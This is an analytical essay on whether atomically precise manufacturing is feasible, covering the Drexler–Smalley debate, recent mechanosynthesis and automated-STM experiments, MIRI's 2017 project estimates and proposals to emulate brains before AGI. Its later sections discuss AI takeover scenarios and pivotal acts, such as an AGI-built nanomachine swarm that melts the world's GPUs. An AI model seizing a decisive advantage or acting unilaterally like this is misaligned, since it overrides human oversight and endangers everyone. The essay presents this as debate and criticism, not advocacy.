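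A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. To make that much in an hour, a factory would have to place about 1.4 × 10²² atoms every second. If each molecular arm placed a million atoms a second, the speed that Freitas assumed in his study of runaway replicators, the factory would need about 14 million billion arms. Nobody could make so many one at a time, but if a small factory could copy its own arms, and the copies could do the same, one arm would grow to that number in about 54 doublings.

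Errors also accumulate. If a part takes a million operations and nine out of ten parts have to be perfect, the tools can fail only about once in ten million operations. A factory could relax this requirement a little by testing small parts and discarding bad ones before assembling larger parts, or by designing products that tolerate a few faults.

### Two ways to start

One route to such a factory starts with hard materials and a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). The STM holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons jump the gap, and the current depends so strongly on distance that the tip can map individual atoms. The tip can also move them. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported using an STM to spell their company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel.

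This route is attractive because it starts with stiff materials and gives direct control over each atom. Its main weakness is that a cupboard-sized microscope does only one thing at a time. Most tips are also metal points whose last few atoms nobody can see, and chemists can hardly predict a reaction without knowing the tip's shape.

The other route starts with proteins and DNA. Drexler proposed it in 1981, in his first paper on the subject, because cells already contain molecular machines. A bacterium's ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, each adding up to about twenty amino acids a second. Researchers can now design new proteins on a computer, and can fold DNA into almost any shape by mixing a long strand with short ones that pin it together. In 2010 a group led by the chemist Nadrian Seeman built a tiny assembly line from DNA, in which a walking molecule passed three stations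 and could pick up a gold particle at each. In 2018 researchers in Munich made a DNA arm that electric fields could swing round in milliseconds.

A test tube can produce trillions of such devices at once, which the microscope cannot do. But proteins and DNA are hundreds of times less stiff than diamond, and water molecules constantly knock them about. Natural molecular machines make use of this buffeting, but it would disrupt a gearbox. The soft devices built so far position things to within nanometres, while mechanosynthesis needs precision of a small fraction of a nanometre. Advocates of this route expect each generation of soft machines to build a stiffer one. A 2007 roadmap by the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle suggested using DNA frameworks to hold harder components in place. The route depends on soft machines building stiffer ones, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

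### Smalley's fingers

The best-known attack on Drexler's chemistry came from Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. The Foresight Institute, which sided with Drexler, attributes the attack to worry about government funding after Bill Joy had made the public afraid of nanotechnology. Smalley's motives don't affect whether he was right.

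Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, and *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* refers to them by their usual names, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Smalley argued that a machine would need many fingers to control a chemical reaction, because a reaction involves several atoms at once. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in a space a nanometre across. The atom being moved would also stick to the finger carrying it, so the machine could not release it in the right place.

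Drexler replied later that year, together with Freitas, Merkle and others, that none of his designs used such fingers. They argued that a tool doesn't have to hold every atom near the reaction, since neighbouring atoms in the solid hold most of them in place. Whether an atom sticks to the tool depends on the strengths of the bonds, and designers can choose the tool. The ribosome also joins molecules in a programmed order without fingers.

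The argument moved to *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work in water and that water-based chemistry cannot make things like steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes or water, to bring molecules together in a controlled way. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the intended reaction.

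Both of Smalley's objections point to real requirements, since a tool has to fit into the available space and release its cargo. But he did not show that every possible tool would fail to meet them, as he needed to do to prove impossibility. Drexler's example, the ribosome, proves that a machine can build molecules to a program, but it is soft and works in water, so it leaves open whether stiff tools in a vacuum can do the same. Answering that question required an experiment, and a small relevant one appeared in the same year. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses forces rather than currents, to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and to put one back, mechanically and without a voltage. This showed that a tip can both take hold of an atom and release it, but not that anybody could build something this way.

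The US Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and a council committee answered in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*, a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that one can calculate how such systems might perform. But it thought nobody could yet predict with confidence what speeds, error rates, efficiency or complexity they would reach, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that connected with the theory. The committee found no law of nature that rules out nanofactories, but also no good reason to expect one by any particular date. People on both sides of the dispute over feasibility have quoted the report as support.

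In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a short assessment of the risks from atomically precise manufacturing. It found little agreement about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive, and only a few small non-profits working on it explicitly. The assessment was meant to help a funder decide where to spend money and contained no new technical analysis, but it is good evidence about the state of the field in 2015. With so few people working on the technology, little progress would be expected whether or not it was possible.

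### Carbon on silicon

The experiments that the 2006 committee wanted have recently begun to appear. They come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. According to a short biography of one of its scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company was operating as Nanofactory Corporation by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. The Canadian government has paid for part of the research.

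Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, address the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the positions of the tip and the sample. The moving probe is a silicon chip with a pyramid on it, and heating the chip to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top of the pyramid. The researchers scatter specially designed molecules on a facing silicon surface to serve as the sharp points. Each molecule is a rigid cage on three legs, topped by two carbon atoms and capped with an iodine atom. As the chip passes overhead, every upright molecule produces an image of the terrace.

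The same molecules are the tools. A higher voltage knocks off the iodine and exposes a very reactive pair of carbon atoms. The researchers then set the voltage to zero, line the molecule up with one hydrogen atom on the terrace and bring the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. According to their calculations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the reaction while the two are far apart. At 4 K the hydrogen atom would practically never cross that barrier by itself. Pushing the surfaces closer removes the barrier, and the hydrogen moves to the molecule. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

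In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added material. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon terrace, leaving two silicon atoms ready to react. They pressed an uncapped molecule against this spot, again with no voltage. When they drew it back, the bond between the carbon pair and the cage broke, and the pair bridged the two silicon atoms. To place another pair, they moved to a fresh molecule and repeated the procedure.

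The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms, placed in nine pairs. The team also put a second pair on top of one already in place, producing a four-carbon chain in a previously unreported form. The simplest placement succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Setting a second pair next to the first worked 97 per cent of the time. Extending the first of these pairs into a chain worked 92 per cent of the time, and extending the second, where the neighbouring chain can get in the way, worked 84 per cent of the time. The most common identifiable mistake was pulling off a nearby hydrogen atom, which happened nine times in 351 attempts. The finished structures stayed intact for days or weeks at 4 K.

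Much of this success came from preparing the surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where every surface atom is reactive, and it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it tore out a silicon atom. They then made a version with shorter legs and with a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that joins the head to the cage. This tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, though 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. The team used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms. They once knocked a silicon atom loose by accident and picked it up with another tool, which is a simple kind of error correction.

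*Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on these papers, argues that Drexler always accepted the need for many reactions, special tools and automation. He and Smalley disagreed about whether chemistry allows reliable mechanical control of reactions outside water. The experiments count heavily against Smalley on that narrow question. A single molecular tool in a vacuum had enough room to work and released its cargo more than nine times out of ten.

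But the chemistry is still very limited. The tools transfer only hydrogen, silicon and one kind of carbon fragment, at temperatures so low that atoms rarely move on their own. Uncapping the tool still requires a voltage, as does preparing the surface in the carbon experiments. The chains of four carbon atoms are far from a solid block of diamond, and even further from a working bearing. The company also treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, which makes it harder for others to build on the work.

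### Molecules on copper

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have worked on a different part of the problem, automating the human operator's job. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used software to push carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface with an STM tip at about 10 K. One program finds the molecules in the microscope's image, and another assigns each molecule to a target. A third, which learns by trial and error, picks the voltage, current and speed for each push. It receives a small reward for moving a molecule closer to its target and a large one for getting it there.

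The researchers first trained it on pushes with randomly chosen settings, then let it keep learning while it built. It settled on low voltages, high currents and slow movements. They also had it push along the natural rows of the copper surface, where the molecules slide more easily. The largest structure had 37 molecules in a triangular pattern, which makes the electrons in the copper behave like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Measurements confirmed that the electrons behaved this way.

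AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a text from the US Department of Energy, reports that construction took 25 hours and about 900 iterations, at roughly a minute per push. That is about 24 iterations and 40 minutes for every molecule in the final pattern. The text opens by describing an AI working for more than 25 hours without a human operator, but both it and the paper call the system semi-automated. A person had to recondition the tip when it occasionally changed shape and the molecules started to move the wrong way.

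Before the Oak Ridge system, NIST, the US government's measurement institute, had reported a microscope that arranged cobalt atoms on copper by itself. Systems that learn can cope more easily with conditions that change during the work. Planning software can also handle larger designs. *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving* describes structures of up to 420 molecules, though in a simulated microscope.

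None of this is mechanosynthesis, because carbon monoxide binds only loosely to copper and the tip slides it around without forming any strong new bonds. In a test with a smaller structure, the Oak Ridge team counted a molecule as delivered if it came within 0.3 nanometres of its target, about twice the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A nanofactory would need to combine the Ottawa group's chemistry with control that needs no human operator at the microscope.

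### How far there is to go

| | Best results so far | What a nanofactory would need |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one tool | about one push a minute (Oak Ridge) | about a million operations a second |
| Failures when adding atoms | about 7 in 100 (Cowie and colleagues) | about 1 in 10 million, for parts that take a million operations |
| Temperature | 4 K for adding carbon, 77 K for removing silicon | room temperature or above, unless the factory has powerful cooling |
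| Largest result | 18 carbon atoms bonded, or 37 molecules arranged | parts with thousands to millions of atoms, in three dimensions |

The smallest self-copying machine in Freitas's calculations had about 70 million atoms. At one atom a minute, a single microscope would need 133 years to build it, even if it never made a mistake or stopped for maintenance. The Oak Ridge system takes 40 minutes to deliver one molecule, including repeated attempts. A nanofactory arm would be more than two billion times as fast.

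The Ottawa papers report success rates, not speeds, but the procedure is clearly slow. After each small step towards the surface, the researchers take a new image to see whether anything has happened, and they also rely on these images to know what they have built. A tool that works a million times a second leaves no time to take an image, so its reactions have to be reliable enough to go unchecked, or the factory needs a much faster test.

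Reliability is a more urgent problem than speed. With a success rate of 93 per cent, nine placements in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand tries. Speed will matter less at first, because the earliest useful machine only has to help make more tools like itself, not a kilogram of product. Once it can do that, the number of tools can grow by repeated doubling, and a molecular arm can move much faster than a microscope because it is so much smaller. The gap in speed is therefore less discouraging than it looks, provided that somebody builds the first machine that can copy its own tools, and nobody has published an experiment close to that.

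### When it might arrive

Past forecasts have been too optimistic. In the mid-2000s CRN believed that somebody could develop molecular manufacturing within ten years and almost certainly would within twenty. It expected the cost to fall until a government or company would pay for a dedicated programme, and it did not count on help from AI. Twenty years later no large programme has started, so the forecast was wrong about funding at least as much as about chemistry. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the technology would arrive in the 2020s. He extrapolated from the steady progress of computing and miniaturisation and expected AI to advance alongside, so his forecast barely allowed for delays to a particular step that hardly anyone was working on.

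A more recent forecast concerns atomic-level manufacturing, which is much easier than building a nanofactory. Sun (2026), in *中国原子级制造*, reports a lecture by Song Fengqi, who directs an institute for atomic manufacturing at Nanjing University. Song thinks atomic-level manufacturing may become an industry within the next ten years, because chipmakers and others need the precision and because better computers make it possible to design with atoms. Other experts at the event expected AI and automation to speed up trial and error. But their term covers beams of atomic clusters and films one atom thick, as well as the handling of single atoms, so the industry could flourish without producing a nanofactory.

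The Ottawa papers give no date. In 2017 MIRI gave probabilities for a human-built route, but only for a crash project with far more money than the field has ever had. The company's history gives a rough idea of the pace without such a project, since about eighteen years passed between 2008 and the first controlled placement of carbon. Later steps could go faster now that the instrument and the first tools exist. More money would buy more microscopes and chemists, who could test many tools at once.

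AI could help most with designing the tools. Replacing one atom and shortening the legs was enough to turn an unpredictable tool into one that always removed silicon, and there are vastly more candidate molecules than chemists could ever make. Software could search through them, but its predictions would have to be very accurate. When the original tool pulls back, either of two bonds can break. Blue and colleagues calculated that the bonds differ in strength by only 0.03 electronvolts, or about half a per cent, which they considered too close to predict which would break. For now, researchers still have to make each new molecule and test it under the microscope.

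## MIRI's 2017 estimate: could people build decisive nanotechnology without AGI?

In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI and a researcher there estimated how long a large, well-funded project would need to develop powerful nanotechnology. MIRI never published their draft, but Bensinger later quoted from it in the comments on his 2023 essay *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. They based their estimates on intuition rather than a formal model, but they stated their conditions clearly, including that AI would not improve.

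### Machines as capable as living cells

The draft concerned "par-biology" nanotechnology, or molecular machinery roughly as capable as that in living things. This machinery would also be "wet", meaning it works in water, as cells do. The estimates therefore apply to the route through proteins and DNA, and a project could succeed without making diamond parts such as gears.

Such machines are known to be possible, because every cell is full of them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, gives the example of algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and can double in number in less than a day. In other organisms, ribosomes build proteins that make harder materials such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares regard biology as a lower bound on what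 engineers could achieve. Engineers can change several parts of a design at once and choose stronger bonds, whereas evolution can only change existing designs in small steps, each of which has to be useful, and builds mostly with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape.

The power of nanotechnology would come from being able to design new self-copying factories for any purpose. Matching biology would not be enough by itself, since people have used yeast, which is already a self-copying factory, to brew beer for thousands of years.

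Bensinger and his co-author saw three bottlenecks. Researchers did not know how to fit all the pieces together, could not yet do some of the difficult computations that show how to build a material, and lacked certain basic tools for making better tools. Progress on one would probably depend on progress on the others. The two authors expected that the world's best scientists and engineers, if they concentrated on the problem, would need no more than ten times the computing power that Google used for research projects in 2016.

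### The estimates

| Project | Time allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty copies of John von Neumann in five teams, with many technicians and other support staff | 25 years | 50 per cent |
| $10 billion and a leader who can attract top researchers | 10 years | 15 per cent |
| The same | 25 years | 40 per cent |
| $20 billion and the same kind of leader | 50 years | 85 per cent |

Von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, here represents the best scientific talent imaginable. For the more realistic projects, the authors suggested a leader like Elon Musk. Success means developing nanotechnology that would have given a group a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2017. All four figures assume no advances in AI algorithms after 2017, and the last three also assume no other large disruption.

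These figures imply that time matters much more than money. The ten-year and 25-year projects both have $10 billion, but the ten-year project has less than half the chance of success, even though it can spend $1 billion a year. The 25-year and 50-year projects each spend $400 million a year. This pattern makes sense if each generation of tools can be developed only after the one before. Treated as stages of a single project, the figures give a chance of success of about 1.6 per cent in each of the first ten years, 2.3 per cent in each of the next fifteen and more than 5 per cent in each of the last twenty-five.

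Other features of the estimate are harder to justify. Replacing an ordinary elite project with fifty von Neumanns adds only ten percentage points to the chance of success, perhaps because talent is not the main limit or because the figures are loose. Bensinger and his co-author also wrote that they would be very surprised if a single team of ten von Neumanns needed more than 500 years. Fifty von Neumanns working for 25 years would do 125 years of such a team's work, so the project with even odds of success does a quarter of the work they regarded as close to the upper limit. That range is narrow for a technology whose eventual performance nobody could predict with confidence, according to the National Research Council's committee in 2006. Bensinger and his co-author knew that some experts thought the problem much harder, and much of the remaining doubt in their figures came from allowing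 that those experts might be right.

### Why a slow success might not be decisive

A footnote in the draft explains why success refers to the world of 2017. If human engineers improved nanotechnology gradually over several decades, the authors did not necessarily expect it to give anyone a decisive advantage, because results would leak, governments would regulate the work and competitors would develop their own versions. One group could pull ahead much more easily if the technology advanced too quickly for any of this to matter, and the authors believed that AGI could make this happen.

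The chance that a human-built project ends the acute risk period is therefore 40 per cent multiplied by the chance that the project still has a decisive lead when it succeeds. If that second chance were one in four (an invented figure), the result would be 10 per cent. A fifty-year project has the best chance of making the technology work, but it gives everyone else fifty years to catch up. A ten-year project is more likely to keep its lead, but it would probably fail to make the technology work.

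An AGI could avoid this trade-off by doing the work faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, 25 years of thought would take about 22 hours. Laboratory work would take longer, but in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they guess that the work is mostly thinking and that testing would not take very long. Some readers of Bensinger's essay objected that new technology always needs repeated experiments, however clever the designer. The Ottawa experiments partly support this objection, since calculation could not reliably predict which of two bonds would break. But even if experiments took a year or two, rivals would have far less warning than a 25-year human project would give them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of a few months could be enough.

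People could try to protect a slow project's lead by forming a coalition, as Drexler wanted, so that fewer capable rivals remained outside. But more people could then leak the project's results, and the coalition's members would have to agree on what to do with the finished technology.

### What the nanotechnology was for

Bensinger and his co-author were interested in nanotechnology largely because of what an early AGI might do with it. Bensinger said the pivotal acts he had in mind often involve the kind of feats Drexler described. The usual example is Yudkowsky's, a swarm of nanomachines that melts the world's GPUs.

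In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) says he does not advocate this. He uses it to indicate how much power a pivotal act requires, and calls it a "mild overestimate" of what it would take to stop somebody else from destroying the world a few months or years later. The machines would have to operate all over the Earth's surface, recognise their targets and leave everything else alone, which he considers a needlessly difficult task to give an AGI. He has said elsewhere that he has an easier act in mind. He has not named it, because he expects every sufficient act to be politically unacceptable, so nobody else can check how much easier it would be.

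People who built a swarm without AGI would have to program the same abilities into it by ordinary means. They would face Drexler's problem of telling dangerous objects from harmless ones, but for computer chips instead of replicators.

Yudkowsky also holds that nothing people can do today would be enough. GPUs are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, five more will be able to. Even if the leading developers all agreed to stop, weaker ones would reach that point later unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. An AI that is safe because it can do very little doesn't help, because everyone else remains free to build a stronger one. People who try to stop AGI without new technology face opponents who are about as capable as they are and don't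 want to be stopped. In *AGI Ruin*, he concludes that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to protect the world, and says that many people have looked for one.

The argument applies to present abilities, so it does not rule out a technology that people might finish in 2050. Bensinger thought that people could develop nanotechnology without AGI, and wanted society to put a lot of resources into trying. But he expected misaligned AGI to destroy humanity first, so he had somewhat more hope of getting nanotechnology from an AGI. For the same reason, he favoured an attempt at emulation, which might supply a thousand fast researchers. Yudkowsky's point about equally capable opponents does count against the slow route, because rivals who match a project today could well still match it after 25 years in which everyone reads much the same research.

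### Who should hold such power?

Much of the criticism of pivotal acts comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who can tolerate its hostility to the rest of the world. They will find it hard to work with outsiders, and as the company grows they will start to suspect each other. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Employees who leave will tell others about the plan, and frightened competitors will then hurry and take more risks with safety.

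Critch also argues that, even if AGI is this dangerous, it doesn't follow that the first company with a safe AGI should stop other projects itself. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of those projects probably will if the world allows them to continue. But before the company is able to stop them, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI. Critch does want humanity to have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as the AGI companies are not the ones planning to build it.

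In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he gives an example of the shared effort he prefers, in which many states and companies make the internet far more secure and install devices that shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking how these devices would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would be in charge. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. A reader of the earlier essay similarly objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan when most institutions are unconcerned.

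These replies weaken Critch's example more than his argument. An effective ban on AGI would be intrusive whoever enforced it, and he has not shown that governments would agree to one. But a company's plan to attack its competitors would still frighten them even if nobody had a better idea. Building the protection in stages would also let people notice mistakes before the whole system is in place.

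Critch's worries about secrecy and fear are more serious for human-built nanotechnology, because a large staff would have to hold the same alarming intention for decades. Another reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described a trade-off in which a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. A slow project would probably have only a small technical lead when it finished, so it would need a lot of political support. With enough support, its leaders might be able to negotiate a ban on AGI without building nanotechnology.

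Other critics object that whoever can stop everyone else from building AGI has become a kind of world government. A small group with that much power would be tempted to use it for other purposes, and the nearest real government would probably try to seize it first. Defenders of pivotal acts answer that the group would only have to prevent AGI disasters, and could then spend years debating humanity's future with everyone else. They admit the moral hazard but consider it better than extinction. That argument might justify taking the power in an emergency, but it provides no way to make the group give it up. Yudkowsky has conceded that he cannot see how anyone would realistically get into this position in a world like today's, even if the alignment problem were solved.

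### How long would it last?

Destroying one kind of hardware would only delay AGI. Yudkowsky does not count the destruction of every chip factory as a pivotal act, because within a generation people would rebuild the factories or find algorithms that could run AGI on older machines. Critics say that destroying GPUs would have similar limits, because ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and engineers could learn how the nanomachines recognise GPUs and design chips they would miss. Yudkowsky replied that the nanomachines would also have to prevent anyone from assembling new GPU clusters. One of his defenders added that a group with such machines could respond to countermeasures as they appeared.

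This answer deals with the technical problem but makes the political one worse. Having machines keep looking for forbidden computers means permanent inspection, and somebody has to decide what the machines look for as computing changes. Destroying the computers once would not require governing anyone afterwards, but the danger would return. One critic pointed out that a person who expects AGI to kill everyone within two years might accept a ten-year delay. The delay would help only if people used it to solve the alignment problem or agree on a lasting ban.

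### The estimate in December 2026

AI has advanced since 2017, so the estimate's main condition has failed. The biggest change for wet nanotechnology is in protein design. Ireland (2026), in *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’*, describes how the biochemist David Baker's group wrote software to predict how chains of amino acids fold, then ran it backwards to find chains that would fold into a shape they wanted. In October 2026 UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source AI model that does better than its predecessors on difficult design problems. The University of Manchester's *Manchester helps validate AI protein design breakthrough* reports laboratory tests of AI-designed enzymes for a key step in making the drug lenacapavir. Software like this makes the draft's second bottleneck, computation, much less serious. The draft's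 estimate of the computing power needed is also small by today's standards.

Progress on tools has been much slower. Xinhua's *Scientists in Australia reveal first artificial protein motor capable of directional movement* (2026) describes Tumbleweed, a protein machine with three "feet" that walks along a DNA track. It is the result of two decades of research. It has walked about 100 nanometres in six steps, taking about 16 seconds per step. Kinesin, a natural protein that carries cargo inside cells, can take 200 steps in one second. Tumbleweed also moves only when researchers change the chemicals around it. Its speed may improve quickly now that it works, but it doesn't build anything, and a par-biology factory would need many different machines working together without anyone prompting each step.

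Nobody has started a $10 billion project, so the draft's timeline has not begun. A 25-year project that began now would finish in 2051. If AGI is likely within five to ten years, as the 2026 memo on emulation forecasts, the most relevant figure is the draft's 15 per cent for ten years. Better AI is a good reason to raise that figure, though nobody can say by how much. But the chance of keeping a decisive lead has probably fallen, because rivals can use the same software, and an open-source model is available to all of them.

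AI could also help with the remaining bottlenecks by working out how the parts should fit together and by planning and running the experiments that lead to better tools. But an AI that could do all of this would be doing most of a scientist's job, and its developers would have to know they could trust it before they let it design self-copying machines.

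## Emulation before AGI: the proposal of Salamon, Shulman and Bostrom

An emulated scientist could do that job too, and might be easier to trust. In 2011 Anna Salamon gave a talk at the AGI-11 conference about developing emulations first and letting them build the AGI. MIRI (2014) released the recording and described the talk as joint work with Carl Shulman from when both were on its staff. Salamon's abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

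### The case for emulations first

Salamon's talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, starts with how AGI could change the world very quickly. Its owners could copy it, run it on faster hardware and have it improve itself. An AGI with the wrong goals could therefore do enormous damage, and Salamon thought AGIs could have a much wider range of goals than animals do. Emulations would also be fast and easy to copy, but they would start with human goals, and she called them a "relatively known quantity".

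This familiarity would let people prepare safeguards. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose its volunteers, and plan the rules and incentives they would work under, before anyone had scanned a brain. Nobody can design detailed safeguards for an AGI whose workings are still unknown. Once an emulation was running, the project could restart it many times from the same saved state and see how it behaved in different situations, which no employer can do with a living person. Salamon compared such a workplace to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and conceded that moral objections might rule it out.

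An emulation would be most familiar to us on its first day. Psychologists have studied people who have bodies, grow old and live at the same speed as those around them, but nobody has studied how a person behaves after a subjective century inside a computer.

Salamon's other main argument concerns speed. She pointed out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. Suppose a project has a lead of L calendar years in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations s times as fast as a living person. The emulations then have

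L × s

subjective years before anyone catches up. With a four-year lead and a thousandfold speed, that is 4,000 years, or about as long as from the Bronze Age to today. At a hundred times human speed it is still 400 years. Developers in a close race are tempted to neglect safety, whereas these emulations could take their time over it.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects early emulations to run at no more than about five times human speed, which would turn four years into about twenty at most. The lead might also be hard to keep. Spies helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb by 1949, and an emulation would be easier to steal than a bomb factory because it is a file, which a thief with enough hardware could run without repeating the research.

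The speedup would also apply only to thinking. During those 4,000 subjective years, the outside world would complete only four years of laboratory experiments and computing. This limit hardly matters if making AGI safe is mainly a theoretical problem, but if the emulations had to train large AI systems and study the results, they would spend most of their time waiting.

Salamon thought emulations would have an advantage because computers would seem slow to them. Yudkowsky had joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so they would not see computers getting faster. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have 2.7 subjective years to watch an experimental AI run for one day. Emulations would also have much more thinking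 time per unit of computing power, which should encourage them to understand their designs rather than rely on brute force.

### Why Salamon called emulation unstable

Salamon did not expect emulation to stabilise the world by itself. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. A world with emulations would therefore end up with either AGI or a lasting halt to research.

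The stable outcomes in her scheme were extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The present is unstable because it will eventually lead to one of these. A world with emulations would be unstable for the same reason, so its value depends on whether it would make the good outcomes more likely.

The emulations might also change before they built anything. Salamon compared the brain to badly organised software, which is hard to improve part by part. But evolution improved it by trying variations, and people could do the same with an emulation's brain or education and copy whatever worked. An owner could save an emulation at its most productive moment and return to that copy whenever its mood or opinions changed. A dictator could do the same to keep everyone's goals fixed. Groups of identical copies might take over,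 and prolonged competition might favour emulations with useful skills but little else that people value.

Salamon thought the odds were probably better with emulation than without it. She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which would tell researchers how to interpret the images. She considered neuroscience the most likely bottleneck and thought more funding could ease it. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more. She concluded only that the plan was worth investigating.

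Later in 2011, participants at a workshop following that year's Singularity Summit were more negative. They put the chance of a good outcome at about 14 per cent if AI designed from scratch came first. Even so, their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, mainly because this would bring superintelligence sooner.

### Bostrom's two transitions

Bostrom discussed the plan in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* but did not endorse it. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out his doubts about the plan's advantages. People understand human minds better than they understand AI, but they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. An emulation would inherit human values only if it was a good enough copy, and a cruder copy might still do profitable work. Human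 nature is also not obviously a desirable model, since people are often not very nice.

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, was also concerned about the quality of the first copies. He wanted the first widely used emulations to be mentally stable, loyal and humane, but technology improves gradually, so untrustworthy emulations might come first.

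Emulations might arrive more gradually than AI, because they would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom wasn't sure of this. A slower change would give people longer to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered dangerous.

His larger objection, which he also made to developing nanotechnology first, was that humanity would still have to face AI afterwards. AI designed from scratch doesn't have to keep the structure of a brain, so it should eventually become more powerful than any emulation. If emulation comes first, humanity therefore faces two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and a later one to AI.

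Bostrom agreed that emulations would probably make the transition to AI safer. The transition would be less abrupt, because the world would already contain many fast minds. Emulations would also be closer to the AI in ability than ordinary people are, so they should find the AI easier to control. If emulations were cleverer than people, they would be better at the research, and the project that developed them would have a longer lead.

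Let e be the risk of disaster from emulations, q the risk from AI that arrives after them, and p the risk from AI that arrives without them. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e)(1 − q) > 1 − p.

If p is 30 per cent and e is 10 per cent (these figures are invented), q has to be below about 22 per cent. Emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by about a quarter just to make up for the risk they bring themselves.

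Bostrom could not say whether they would do so. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who were pessimistic about humans learning to control AI and not very worried about brain-like AI or rival powers. It was also stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, since extra funding would then be more likely to change which came first.

### How emulation research could produce brain-like AI

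Functionalisation, or finding the rules by which neurons work, is the part of an emulation project that would help AI developers most. For example, if neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns, a developer could use the same method to train a large artificial network on anything. The resulting system might be as capable as a person without anyone's memories, affections or conscience.

Brain-like AI is also easier to build than an emulation because it tolerates more mistakes. It has to work, but it does not have to preserve a particular person, and its developers can fill any gaps in their knowledge with ordinary machine learning. They would therefore probably finish first.

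Tsvi Benson-Tilsen developed this argument at length in the 2026 forum post in which he calls emulation research net harmful. He thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems on the way to one would do harm. Most projects that make any progress will end up in that range.

In his example, a careful project would emulate a mouse before it tried a human. The emulated mouse would be harmless, but somebody else could take its cortex, enlarge it many times and train it as an AI. If the project went on to monkeys and chimpanzees, each success would give AI developers a better starting point.

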